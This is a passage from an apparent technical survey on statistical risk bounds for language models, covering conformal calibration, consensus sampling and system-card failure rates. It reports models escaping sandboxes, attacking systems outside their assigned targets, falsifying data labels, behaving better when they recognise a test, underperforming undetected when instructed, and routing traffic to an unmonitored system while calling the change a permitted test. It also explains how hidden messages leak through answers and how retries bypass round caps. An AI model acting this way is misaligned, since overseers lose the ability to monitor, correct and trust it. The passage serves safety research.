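False flags raise the labelled risk. If the judge also flags a fraction f of harmless answers and the scheme answers every request, then L = (1 − m) × h + f × (1 − h), which gives h = (L − f) / (1 − m − f). Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With L = 1%, m = 20% and f = 0.5%, the true risk is about 0.63%, so in this case the labels overstate it. Many false flags also make the scheme withhold good answers. If f is 5%, a model that never does harm can answer only about a fifth of requests and stay within a 1% target, unless the filter can predict which answers the judge will wrongly flag.

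The miss rate in these formulas applies to the answers the scheme returns, and it can be much higher than the judge's miss rate on answers in general. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the judge would miss 100 of those. A filter trained on the judge's labels will probably miss many of the same answers. Suppose it stops 800 of the 900 harmful answers that the judge can detect, but only 10 of the 100 that it can't. The scheme then returns 190 harmful answers, of which the judge detects 100 and misses 90, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 47%. Stopping more of the detectable answers raises the miss rate further. A filter that stopped all 900 would bring the labelled risk down to zero but still let through most of the other 100.

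Human checks can correct for this if they cover a random sample of the answers the scheme returns. Suppose the judge marks 0.5% of 100,000 returned answers as harmful, and people check 2,000 of them at random. They find eight harmful answers that the judge passed and two harmless ones that it flagged. The net difference is 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%, so the corrected estimate is 0.8%. Its margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm a 1% target.

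An operator could instead set a lower target. If the checks show that the judge misses at most half of the harmful answers returned, calibrating to a labelled risk of 0.5% keeps the true risk at or below 1%. But the miss rate depends on the threshold, so the operator has to repeat the checks at the new threshold.

The most reliable correction is to use the judge only as a score and to calibrate on human labels. The theorem then holds however poor the judge is, and the judge's mistakes lead to more abstentions without weakening the guarantee. But rare harms again need thousands of human labels. People also miss nearly all hidden messages and well-disguised security holes, so no amount of human checking would correct the figures for these harms.

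### A bound on needless interventions

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety scheme with a calibrated bound on something other than harm. At each step, the scheme estimates a value for every candidate token, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model carries on normally from there. It discards tokens with a value below a cut-off c and samples from the rest.

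If the values were exact and some token always met the cut-off, the answer to every prompt would be safe with probability at least c. With c = 0.99, the risk on each prompt would be at most 1%, a guarantee that labelled examples can't provide. But this guarantee requires knowing the exact risk of every partial answer to every prompt. In practice, a small neural network estimates the values, and if all 40 sampled tokens fall below the cut-off, the scheme uses the one with the highest value instead of abstaining.

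The remaining bound limits needless interventions, in which the scheme alters an answer that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the values are exact and the model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, so the odds of harm start at 1 to 9. The value can fall to 0.5 only if the text raises those odds ninefold. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, this happens in at most one in nine of the answers that turn out safe. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore alters at most 11% of safe answers to that prompt.

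Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control for estimated values. They take a set of safe answers, record the lowest value each one reaches, and choose the highest cut-off that keeps needless interventions within a target α. For the HH-RLHF dataset, about 860 of the 1,000 calibration answers were safe, so α = 5% allows 42 safe answers to fall below the cut-off.

This calibration does not use harmful answers. The bound would hold even if the estimated values were random numbers, and the scheme would then intervene about as often on safe answers as on harmful ones. Raising α lets the scheme intervene more, which is the opposite of what raising a limit on harm would do.

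| Limit on needless interventions | Answers judged harmless, HH-RLHF | Answers judged harmless, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

The standard errors for the steered results are between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, so at α = 5% steering made no detectable difference to safety. Steering can also do harm. In one published example, the unsteered model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but the steered model began to describe one.

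These percentages depend on a judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also supplied the labels for training the value network. Einbinder and colleagues checked its verdicts on a balanced sample of 280 answers and agreed with 256 of them (91.4%), after revising its instructions to improve agreement. On HH-RLHF, the judge labeled 16% of unsteered answers harmful, and 6.5% of answers steered at α = 45%. Suppose the judge missed harm in half of the 24 disagreements and flagged safe answers in the other half. If "balanced" means that the judge had labeled half the sample safe, the true rates of harm would be about 22% without steering and 14% with it. If it means that half the sample really was safe, they would be about 9% without steering and almost zero with it. Steering reduces harm in both cases, but the judge is too inaccurate to show whether the risk is below a target of a few percent.

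To bound harm, the operator would need human labels for the steered model's answers. Limiting the share of harmful answers that receive no intervention wouldn't be enough, because the replacement text can be harmful too. A stricter cut-off could even raise the risk on some prompts, because it changes everything the model writes afterwards. Learn then Test allows for this, but the operator would have to generate and label a new set of answers for each cut-off tested.

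## Repeated use: from one answer to many

A service that handles 10 requests a second gives a million answers in about 28 hours, so a risk of one in 100,000 per answer would produce 10 failures in that time, on average. Users also retry the same prompt, or change it after seeing the answer.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose the safest s models in a consensus panel have an average risk of one in a million on every prompt, and R = 10. Each answer then has a risk of at most 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵. The expected number of unsafe answers is the sum of the risks of each answer, so a million answers contain at most 10 unsafe ones on average.

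An operator may want to limit the chance that any of the answers is unsafe. By the union bound, this chance is at most the sum of the individual answers' chances of being unsafe. Here the sum is 10, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. To lower the limit to 1%, the safe models' risk must be at most 0.01 / (1,000,000 × 10), or 10⁻⁹.

| Answers | Expected unsafe answers, at most, if safe risk is 10⁻⁶ | Safe risk needed to keep the chance of any unsafe answer below 1% |
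|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁹ |

The union bound holds whether or not the answers are independent. Assuming independence would relax the requirement in the last row only from 10⁻⁹ to 1.005 × 10⁻⁹.

Testing can't realistically confirm a risk of 10⁻⁹, because that would take about three billion answers without a harmful one. The operator can instead calculate the risk for hidden messages, since an ordinary model produces a particular 30-bit message by chance about once in a billion draws, but no similar calculation exists for bad medical advice.

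These figures are upper bounds from the proof and don't predict how many unsafe answers will appear. For example, if a round succeeds half the time, the true risk is at most twice the reference risk, so a million answers contain at most two unsafe ones on average.

### Adding up the leakage

An unsafe model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits through one answer, which is 3.46 bits for R = 10. Twenty answers can therefore leak up to 69 bits. Each secret card number in the image experiment had 67 bits, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out that 20 answers leak an entire card number. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leakage can accumulate over repeated calls.

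Each answer multiplies the chance of guessing the secret by at most 11, provided the prompts and the safe models reveal nothing about it. For a random 67-bit secret, the chance is below 2 in ten billion after 10 answers. After 19 answers the limit is 41%, and after 20 it exceeds 100%. An operator who replaces a password every 10 answers therefore keeps strong protection, but a credit card number is harder to replace. Lowering R has limited benefit, because even R = 1 allows one bit of leakage per answer.

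Actual leakage can be much slower. Suppose two of three models are identical and safe, s = 2, and the third, unsafe model encodes one bit per answer. A code shared with the reader sorts possible answers into two equally likely halves, one for 0 and one for 1. The unsafe model puts all its probability on the half that matches its bit. Each round returns an answer from that half with probability 1/2 and from the other half with probability 1/4. Two thirds of the returned answers therefore carry the right bit, compared with half by chance. This conveys only about 0.08 bits per answer, so sending 67 bits takes at least 800 answers. A better code could shorten this somewhat.

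### New prompts, retries and adaptive users

If prompts arrive independently from the same stream, the expected number of harmful answers is the number of answers times the average risk. A calibrated target of 5% means up to 50,000 harmful answers per million on average. The actual number can differ a lot from this average because the same threshold applies to every answer. In the earlier example with 500 labelled cases, the true risk varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so totals of 40,000 or 60,000 would be unsurprising.

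When users retry prompts, the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose the average risk is 1% per answer and users draw 100 answers to each prompt. If every prompt has a risk of 1%, 63% of prompts produce at least one harmful answer. If one prompt in 100 always produces harm and the others never do, the share stays at 1%. Both cases satisfy the same calibrated bound, so the operator can infer little from it about retries.

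Retries are an additional problem for consensus sampling, because each time a user resubmits a prompt after an abstention, the service allows R more rounds. A user who keeps trying until an answer appears removes the cap on rounds, and the risk can then reach the reference risk divided by Z. In the earlier example with 500-token answers, that is about 150 times the reference risk, however small the operator made R. A service could store the first result for each prompt, including an abstention, and return it whenever the prompt is resubmitted, but a user could get around this by changing one word.

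Adaptive users choose each prompt based on earlier answers, which breaks the exchangeability that calibrated bounds need. The bound for consensus sampling still holds, but the reference risk may rise. If a user finds a prompt on which the safe models' risk is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the limit for R = 10 rises from 0.001% to 1%. In a conversation, the prompt also includes the earlier answers, which the unsafe models helped to select.

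Research on copyright shows that limiting what each answer reveals can fail to protect the training data over many answers. In Cohen's counterexample, a model within k bits of a safe one on every prompt leaks k bits of its training data with each query. At 3 bits per query, extracting a passage that compresses to 6,000 bits takes 2,000 queries. The prompts are fixed in advance, so the user needs no skill or knowledge of the data. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi also used repeated generation to attack a variant of CP-k, and Cohen reports that their attack could reliably induce copies of a chosen work. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its limit covers everything a user does with the trained model.

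### Time to the first unsafe answer

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures risk by the number of answers drawn from a prompt until the first unsafe one. If draws are independent and each has risk p, the average wait is 1/p. But the average is a poor guide to how many draws are safe. At a risk of one in 1,000, the average wait is 1,000 draws, yet the first unsafe answer comes within 105 draws 10% of the time.

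It is often impossible to measure the wait directly. If we draw 500 answers to each prompt, we learn the exact wait only for prompts that fail within those draws. For the others, we know only that the wait is longer. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call such data censored, and survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles them. Recording a prompt as safe because it didn't fail in 500 draws would be a mistake, because it could still fail on a later draw.

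Davidov and colleagues therefore calculate a lower limit L for each prompt. With a 90% target, the first unsafe answer should come no earlier than draw L for at least 90% of future prompts.

1. Train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, how the waiting time is distributed. For any level τ, such as 5%, it estimates the number of draws by which a share τ of waits would have ended.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts. Give each one a probability of being tested, then decide at random which ones to test.
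3. For each tested prompt, draw answers until one is unsafe or until a preset number of draws.
4. For each level τ, estimate how often an unsafe answer comes before the predicted limit. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being tested counts as four prompts.
5. Use the highest level at which this estimate, and the estimate at every lower level, is at most 10%.

Suppose that of 100 calibration prompts, 50 are certain to be tested and 50 have a one-in-four chance. If two prompts from each group fail too early, the estimate is (2 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 10%.

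Large weights make this estimate noisy, so the method sets the testing probabilities to keep the average weight as low as the budget allows. Prompts with long predicted waits need more draws, so the method tests them less often. A prompt that needs 400 draws is half as likely to be tested as one that needs 100, unless the budget is large enough to test the 100-draw prompt every time. The researchers must set the number of draws before they see any answers, because drawing longer whenever the first few look suspicious would bias the estimate.

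The guarantee includes a margin for sampling error, which depends on the largest weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts and 90% confidence, the margin is about 3 percentage points if every prompt is tested and 15 points if the largest weight is 10. A nominal level of 90% therefore guarantees about 87% in the first case and 75% in the second.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, completed each sentence from its first half, and a classifier called Detoxify labelled the results. The experiment used about 30 million completions. The calibrated limits held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget and varied little over five runs. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious. A simpler version, which set the number of draws without using the prompt, missed the target at small budgets.

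An operator could use these limits to decide how many retries to allow. A new prompt needs only one call to the prediction model and no test draws. The guarantee holds even when the answers to one prompt depend on each other, as they do when an automated attack keeps revising its approach. But the calibration has to use the same kind of attack, and the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution.

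The 90% is an average over prompts, so it may not hold for the prompts with the longest limits, which an operator would trust with the most retries. Davidov and colleagues also treated Detoxify's labels as correct. They capped every limit below 2,400 draws, so their experiment provides no assurance about a million answers.

In preliminary work on three models, Topol (2026) applies survival analysis to jailbreaks, aiming to estimate hazard functions, which give the chance that the next attempt succeeds if all earlier ones failed. This chance stays constant when one prompt is retried independently, but it should rise when the attacker learns from failures.

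### Dividing an error budget between stages

Some systems use several models to answer one request. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one takes over if the first model's confidence is too low. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates such a system by giving each stage a share of the total error budget.

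The stages' error shares can be added because at most one stage accepts an answer to each request, and each stage's errors are counted as a share of all requests, not just those whose answers it accepts.

Sun and colleagues first choose the budgets and confidence thresholds on a separate set of data. They then run the complete cascade on new labelled requests. A stage passes if (errors + 1) / (requests + 1) is at most its budget, the same correction as in ordinary conformal risk control. They deploy the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise use a fallback chosen in advance.

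The proof shows that each stage's expected contribution to the error, counted only when that stage passes, is at most its budget. Since the cascade runs only if all stages pass, the total expected error is at most the sum of the budgets. This holds even if the stages' errors are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Dividing the budget makes certification stricter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a cascade with a total budget of 25% failed certification because its last stage had one error too many.

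| Stage | Budget | Errors allowed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.6% | 45 of 318 | 30 |
| GLM-4-9B | 7.3% | 22 of 318 | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1% | 10 of 384 | 11 |

The corrected error rates add up to only 18.2%, so a single check of the total would probably have passed. But checking each stage separately shows the operator which stage caused the failure.

The main results use a total budget of 45%, which is far too high for a safety limit. At that setting, GLM-4-9B alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, it solved 86.7% of the problems, while the cascade solved 75.3%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the certification errors add up to about 40% of requests, but the error rate on the test questions was 16.7%. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap, so the certification and test questions probably weren't exchangeable.

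The bound also leaves out some answers that users receive. If no stage is confident enough, the cascade returns the answer with the highest confidence, which counts as zero loss. This happened on three of the 300 GSM8K test problems, and the published accuracy implies that all three answers were wrong.

### From cascades to agents

A cascade returns one answer per request, but an AI agent may act at every step, and each action changes what it sees next. Error budgets can still limit the chance that a run includes a harmful step, because that chance is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances. This requires complete runs that are exchangeable with future ones. Limiting harm to 1% of 20-step runs with equal budgets allows each step 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 labelled runs, compared with 99 for checking only whether a run did any harm. Sun and colleagues leave requests that depend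 on earlier ones to future work.

Kalai and colleagues likewise leave extending consensus sampling to agents as an open question. For a run of 20 answers, adding up the single-answer bounds gives a limit of 20 × R × the reference risk. With R = 10 and a reference risk of one in a million, that is one in 5,000 per run. But this requires the safe models to be safe in every situation the agent can reach, and the unsafe models influence which situations those are. The sum also doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of steps, such as five individually harmless edits that together create a security hole.

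To cover such harm, one can compare the whole run with a run by the safe models alone. Suppose again that there are three models, two of them safe and identical. The third can then roughly double the probability of a rare action at each step, so over 20 steps the factor can reach 2²⁰, or about a million. Setting R = 1 removes this increase, but the unsafe model can then force an abstention with probability one half at each step, so only about one 20-step run in a million would finish.

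The sampler could instead treat a complete run as one long answer and accept or reject it at the end, which would bring the factor back to R. The agent would have to carry out each run in a simulation first, since a rejected run must not have sent any emails or moved any money. Long runs would also have the same overlap problem as long texts, so the sampler would rarely accept one.

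## Proven bounds and the observed safety of deployed models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises launch safety in seven points about test results, safeguards and monitoring, none of which is a bound on the model's output distribution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month, based on evaluations and an overall judgement of risk. Both companies rely mainly on measured rates, which they get by running a model many times and counting how often it does something wrong.

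### Failure rates in recent system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. The largest test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replayed 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra produce a new one, while another model simulated the results of Astra's commands. A monitor graded the outcome from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

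The card also includes tests by outside organizations. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data labels, then repeated the test with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It counted how often Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, first with instructions that didn't mention the internet and then with instructions that more explicitly ruled it out.

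Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Escaping was the only way to solve most of the scenarios.

| Test | Model | Failures | Rate | 95% upper limit |
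|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, level 3 or above | GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.083% |
| Coding tasks, level 3 or above | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 of 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.16% |
| Coding tasks, level 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 54,218 | 0% | 0.006% |
| False data labels | GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| False data labels, harm explained | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | 0.015% |
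| Attacks outside the exercise | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 | 12% | 15% |
| Attacks outside the exercise, internet ruled out | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Using resources outside the sandbox | Mythos 5.2 | about 56 of 1,800 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Using resources outside the sandbox | Opus 5.5 | about 59 of 1,800 | 3.3% | 4.1% |

The upper limits are new calculations that treat the trials as independent.

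The rates in the two AISI rows differ by a factor of 30 because the instructions differed. A rate like this describes a model with a particular prompt in a particular environment, so it isn't a measure of "the risk of Astra". Many tests also use deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI builds its main benchmark for harmful requests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

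Other tests measure resistance to attack. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 prompt injections and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

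### What a clean test supports

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np). This is 5% when np is about 3. If p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on p after n trials without a failure. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

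By this rule, 3,000 clean trials support a claim of 0.1%, and a claim of 10⁻⁹ needs about 3 billion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 3 billion answers of 500 tokens would cost about $60 million, a large but not impossible sum. But somebody would also have to judge the answers. A judge model that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000 would leave people with 30,000 flags to check, and any harmful answer it missed would count as a pass.

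OpenAI reports that Astra circumvented restrictions 0.0% of the time in a set of simulated office and browser tasks, but this result is hard to interpret without the number of trials. No failures in 50 trials would be consistent with a true rate as high as 6%, while none in 50,000 would be consistent with a rate of only up to 0.006%. The same row of the table lists 0.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate that rounds to 0.2% requires more than 400 trials, so if Astra had about as many, the upper limit on its true rate is below 0.75%.

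The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble future use. OpenAI's coding tasks came from its own staff, and many of them may be alike. If the 54,218 tasks provide only as much information as 5,000 independent ones, the upper limit on the rate of level-4 behaviour rises from 0.006% to 0.06%.

OpenAI could claim a calibrated bound from the same data. Conformal risk control adds one error to the 34 observed and divides by 54,219, which gives 0.065%, so a target of 0.1% would be met without filtering any actions. The guarantee would cover level-3 flags from this monitor, on tasks exchangeable with those in the simulation. OpenAI warns that the results are less useful for predicting safety outside the company, where the tasks are different. The simulation isn't perfectly realistic either. When a judge model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it picked Astra's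 simulated run 42.6% of the time, while 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can pass any number of trials. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about its alignment. The AI publication Transformer raises the concern that Astra might be pretending to be well-behaved in order to pass. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models except Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards.

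OpenAI tried to account for the effect by removing every coding task on which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had expressed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer over all tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the filter only catches awareness that appears in what the models wrote.

The 12% from AISI's exercise could also overstate the danger, if Astra attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly noticed inaccuracies in it. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

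The proof for consensus sampling doesn't depend on what a model believes about its situation, because the sampler uses the probabilities that the models assign during actual use. But an operator who estimates the reference risk from tests has the same problem as OpenAI and Apollo.

### What a provider would need

To claim a consensus bound, a provider needs the probability each model assigns to every candidate answer, and hidden reasoning makes this impractical to compute. OpenAI can run Astra without reasoning but has no plans to make that setting available. Customers therefore can't calculate the probability of a finished Astra answer, even if the interface returns token probabilities. Internally, OpenAI could treat the reasoning and the answer as one long text when sampling, but this would reduce the overlap between models.

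Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold probabilities, because seeing them makes it easier for a competitor to train a copy of a model on its outputs. Anthropic says it is defending its models against this kind of copying.

A product's safeguards change its output distribution too. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 does if it is about biology. A sampler that used Fable's own probabilities would be wrong for those requests. A provider could run the sampler first and then filter its answers, which preserves the bound as long as the filter only withholds answers. If another model replaces the withheld answers, that model's risk has to be included in the total risk.

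The models also need a common output space. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* defines each model's possible outputs by its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and its maximum output length. Two models may cut the same sentence differently, so the sampler has to compare probabilities of the text itself, which in principle means summing the probabilities of every token sequence that spells it. A model assigns probability zero to any answer longer than its limit and to any tool call in a format it can't produce.

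The panel also needs models that are separate from each other. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so they can't count as two. A panel drawn from several companies would require them to give a competitor's service access to their models' probabilities, or let it run the models.

Computation may be the easiest requirement to meet. If half the rounds succeed, a request takes about two generations on average. OpenAI already monitors all customers' tool use with Astra, which it says takes significant compute.

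Abstention is a harder commercial problem. In the strictest tests by Narang and colleagues, consensus sampling returned only one or two of 80 medical answers. Providers work hard to spare users far milder inconvenience. For example, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

Finally, the provider needs evidence about the reference risk. Suppose the safest models on a panel had Astra's rate of 0.063% for level-3 behaviour on every coding task. With R = 10, the ceiling would be 0.63%, ten times Astra's own rate. If people can measure the harm, it makes more sense to use the model with the best record. The consensus bound is worth using when the operator can't tell which model to trust.

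### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the incident mainly involved difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models' task in these evaluations was to carry out attacks, so whether a command did harm depended on which system received it.

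OpenAI then built a test with a similar temptation by taking the hardest ExploitGym problems and planting a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test system, outside the target the agent was supposed to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra made no such attacks, but OpenAI says this doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real use.

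The unsafe set would cover such an incident only if it contained every complete run in which some command reaches a system outside the assigned target. Whether a run belongs to the set depends on the network as well as the commands, because the same attack is harmless in a closed network. Nobody could have specified this set in advance without knowing that commands could reach systems outside the network.

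In principle, consensus sampling can handle an unknown unsafe set, even one that depends on a mistake in the network settings, but its bound is weak when the reference risk is high. If the models on a panel had behaved like Sol in the test, the reference risk would have been about 55%, so the bound would have guaranteed nothing for any R above 1. With AISI's rate of 12% for Astra, the bound is above 100% when R = 10.

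The sampler also could not have safely rehearsed each run before accepting it. In a misconfigured evaluation, the fault was in the environment that the staff believed to be closed, so a rehearsal there would have carried out the real attack.

A calibrated threshold would probably have failed too, because runs from correctly closed environments contain no examples of an agent reaching a real system.

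Scoring each action separately wouldn't have been enough either. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes built trust in a software project by making legitimate contributions, which were harmless by themselves, and then tried to get malicious code accepted. Harm can also involve several agents. On problems much like those behind the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about the presence of other agents and possible contact with them in 43% of sampled runs, while Astra did so in under 4%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their sets of unsafe outputs don't capture harm that arises from multiple interactions.

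OpenAI responded to the incident with stricter isolation and with monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. A network with no route to the outside prevents this kind of breach whatever the model's output distribution, provided somebody has checked the configuration.

### Numbers in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to use one to explain why a system is safe enough. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable before a figure such as 10⁻⁵ can show whether a system meets that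 standard.

A risk bound could be one step in such an argument. Suppose a provider claims that a consensus service gives a harmful answer at most once in 100,000 requests, with R = 10. The argument needs at least three premises:

- The software implements the algorithm correctly.
- The models' reported probabilities are the ones they actually sample from.
- On each prompt, the s safest models have an average risk of at most one in a million.

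If the provider is 95% sure that all three are true, there is a 5% chance that the theorem guarantees nothing about the service. The risk could then be anything, so a cautious reader relying on the theorem alone can't put the overall probability of harm from an answer below about 5%. Lowering the proven figure from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ would barely change that overall probability.

Testing helps because it doesn't depend on the proof's premises. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the premises hold, in which case the risk is at most 0.001%, and tests show that the risk is at most 0.1% even if a premise is false. The overall limit is then 0.95 × 0.001% + 0.05 × 0.1%, or about 0.006%, which is well below the 0.1% that the tests support alone. This works only for harms that the tests can detect.

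Current decisions about catastrophic risks from frontier models rely much more on judgement. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" but doesn't attach a probability to that category. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and asks what number would have triggered the next biological threshold. He agrees with that decision and thinks most such decisions turn out well. A sampling bound wouldn't answer his question, because the threshold is based on how much a model can help someone develop a weapon.

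### Whether the bounds matter yet

One can reasonably argue that sampling bounds are too narrow to matter now. The serious incidents of 2026 involved agents taking many actions, while the strongest theorems cover one answer to one prompt. Ordinary training and testing have also reduced measured failures quickly. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the failure rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A provider that worked on consensus sampling instead would have a method that rarely answers long questions, and its bound would still rise with the risk of the underlying models.

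The case for the bounds is that measured failure rates can't cover harms that are very rare or that nobody can detect. Kalai and colleagues give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a cryptographic random number generator. The US standards agency NIST adopted it, and years later it emerged that it contained an intentional backdoor from the National Security Agency. Counting failures in its ordinary output wouldn't have exposed the backdoor. Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be more realistic to expect some of several independently developed models to be safe than to certify any particular one.

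Recent measurements strengthen this argument. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. When instructed to underperform in an evaluation without being noticed, Astra could evade even monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text, and stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, if monitors detect less, a low count of detected failures is weaker evidence of safety.

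Each argument seems right for a different kind of harm. For toxic replies or unauthorised purchases, thousands of realistic tests are more informative than a bound relative to an unknown reference. But a backdoor or a secret message may go undetected even in billions of tests, and comparing independent models is one of the few available checks.

Monitoring might be a practical place to start. OpenAI's monitor assigns each problem a priority, and the highest priority alerts the security team. Three monitors from different developers could read the same record and each assign a probability to every priority level, without hidden reasoning. With so few possible answers, the monitors would probably overlap well, and an abstention could alert a person. The consensus bound would limit how often one compromised monitor could get an attack marked as harmless, but it would offer little protection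 if all three made the same mistake. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to send a model's traffic to an unmonitored system and described the change as a permitted test. The monitor didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag.
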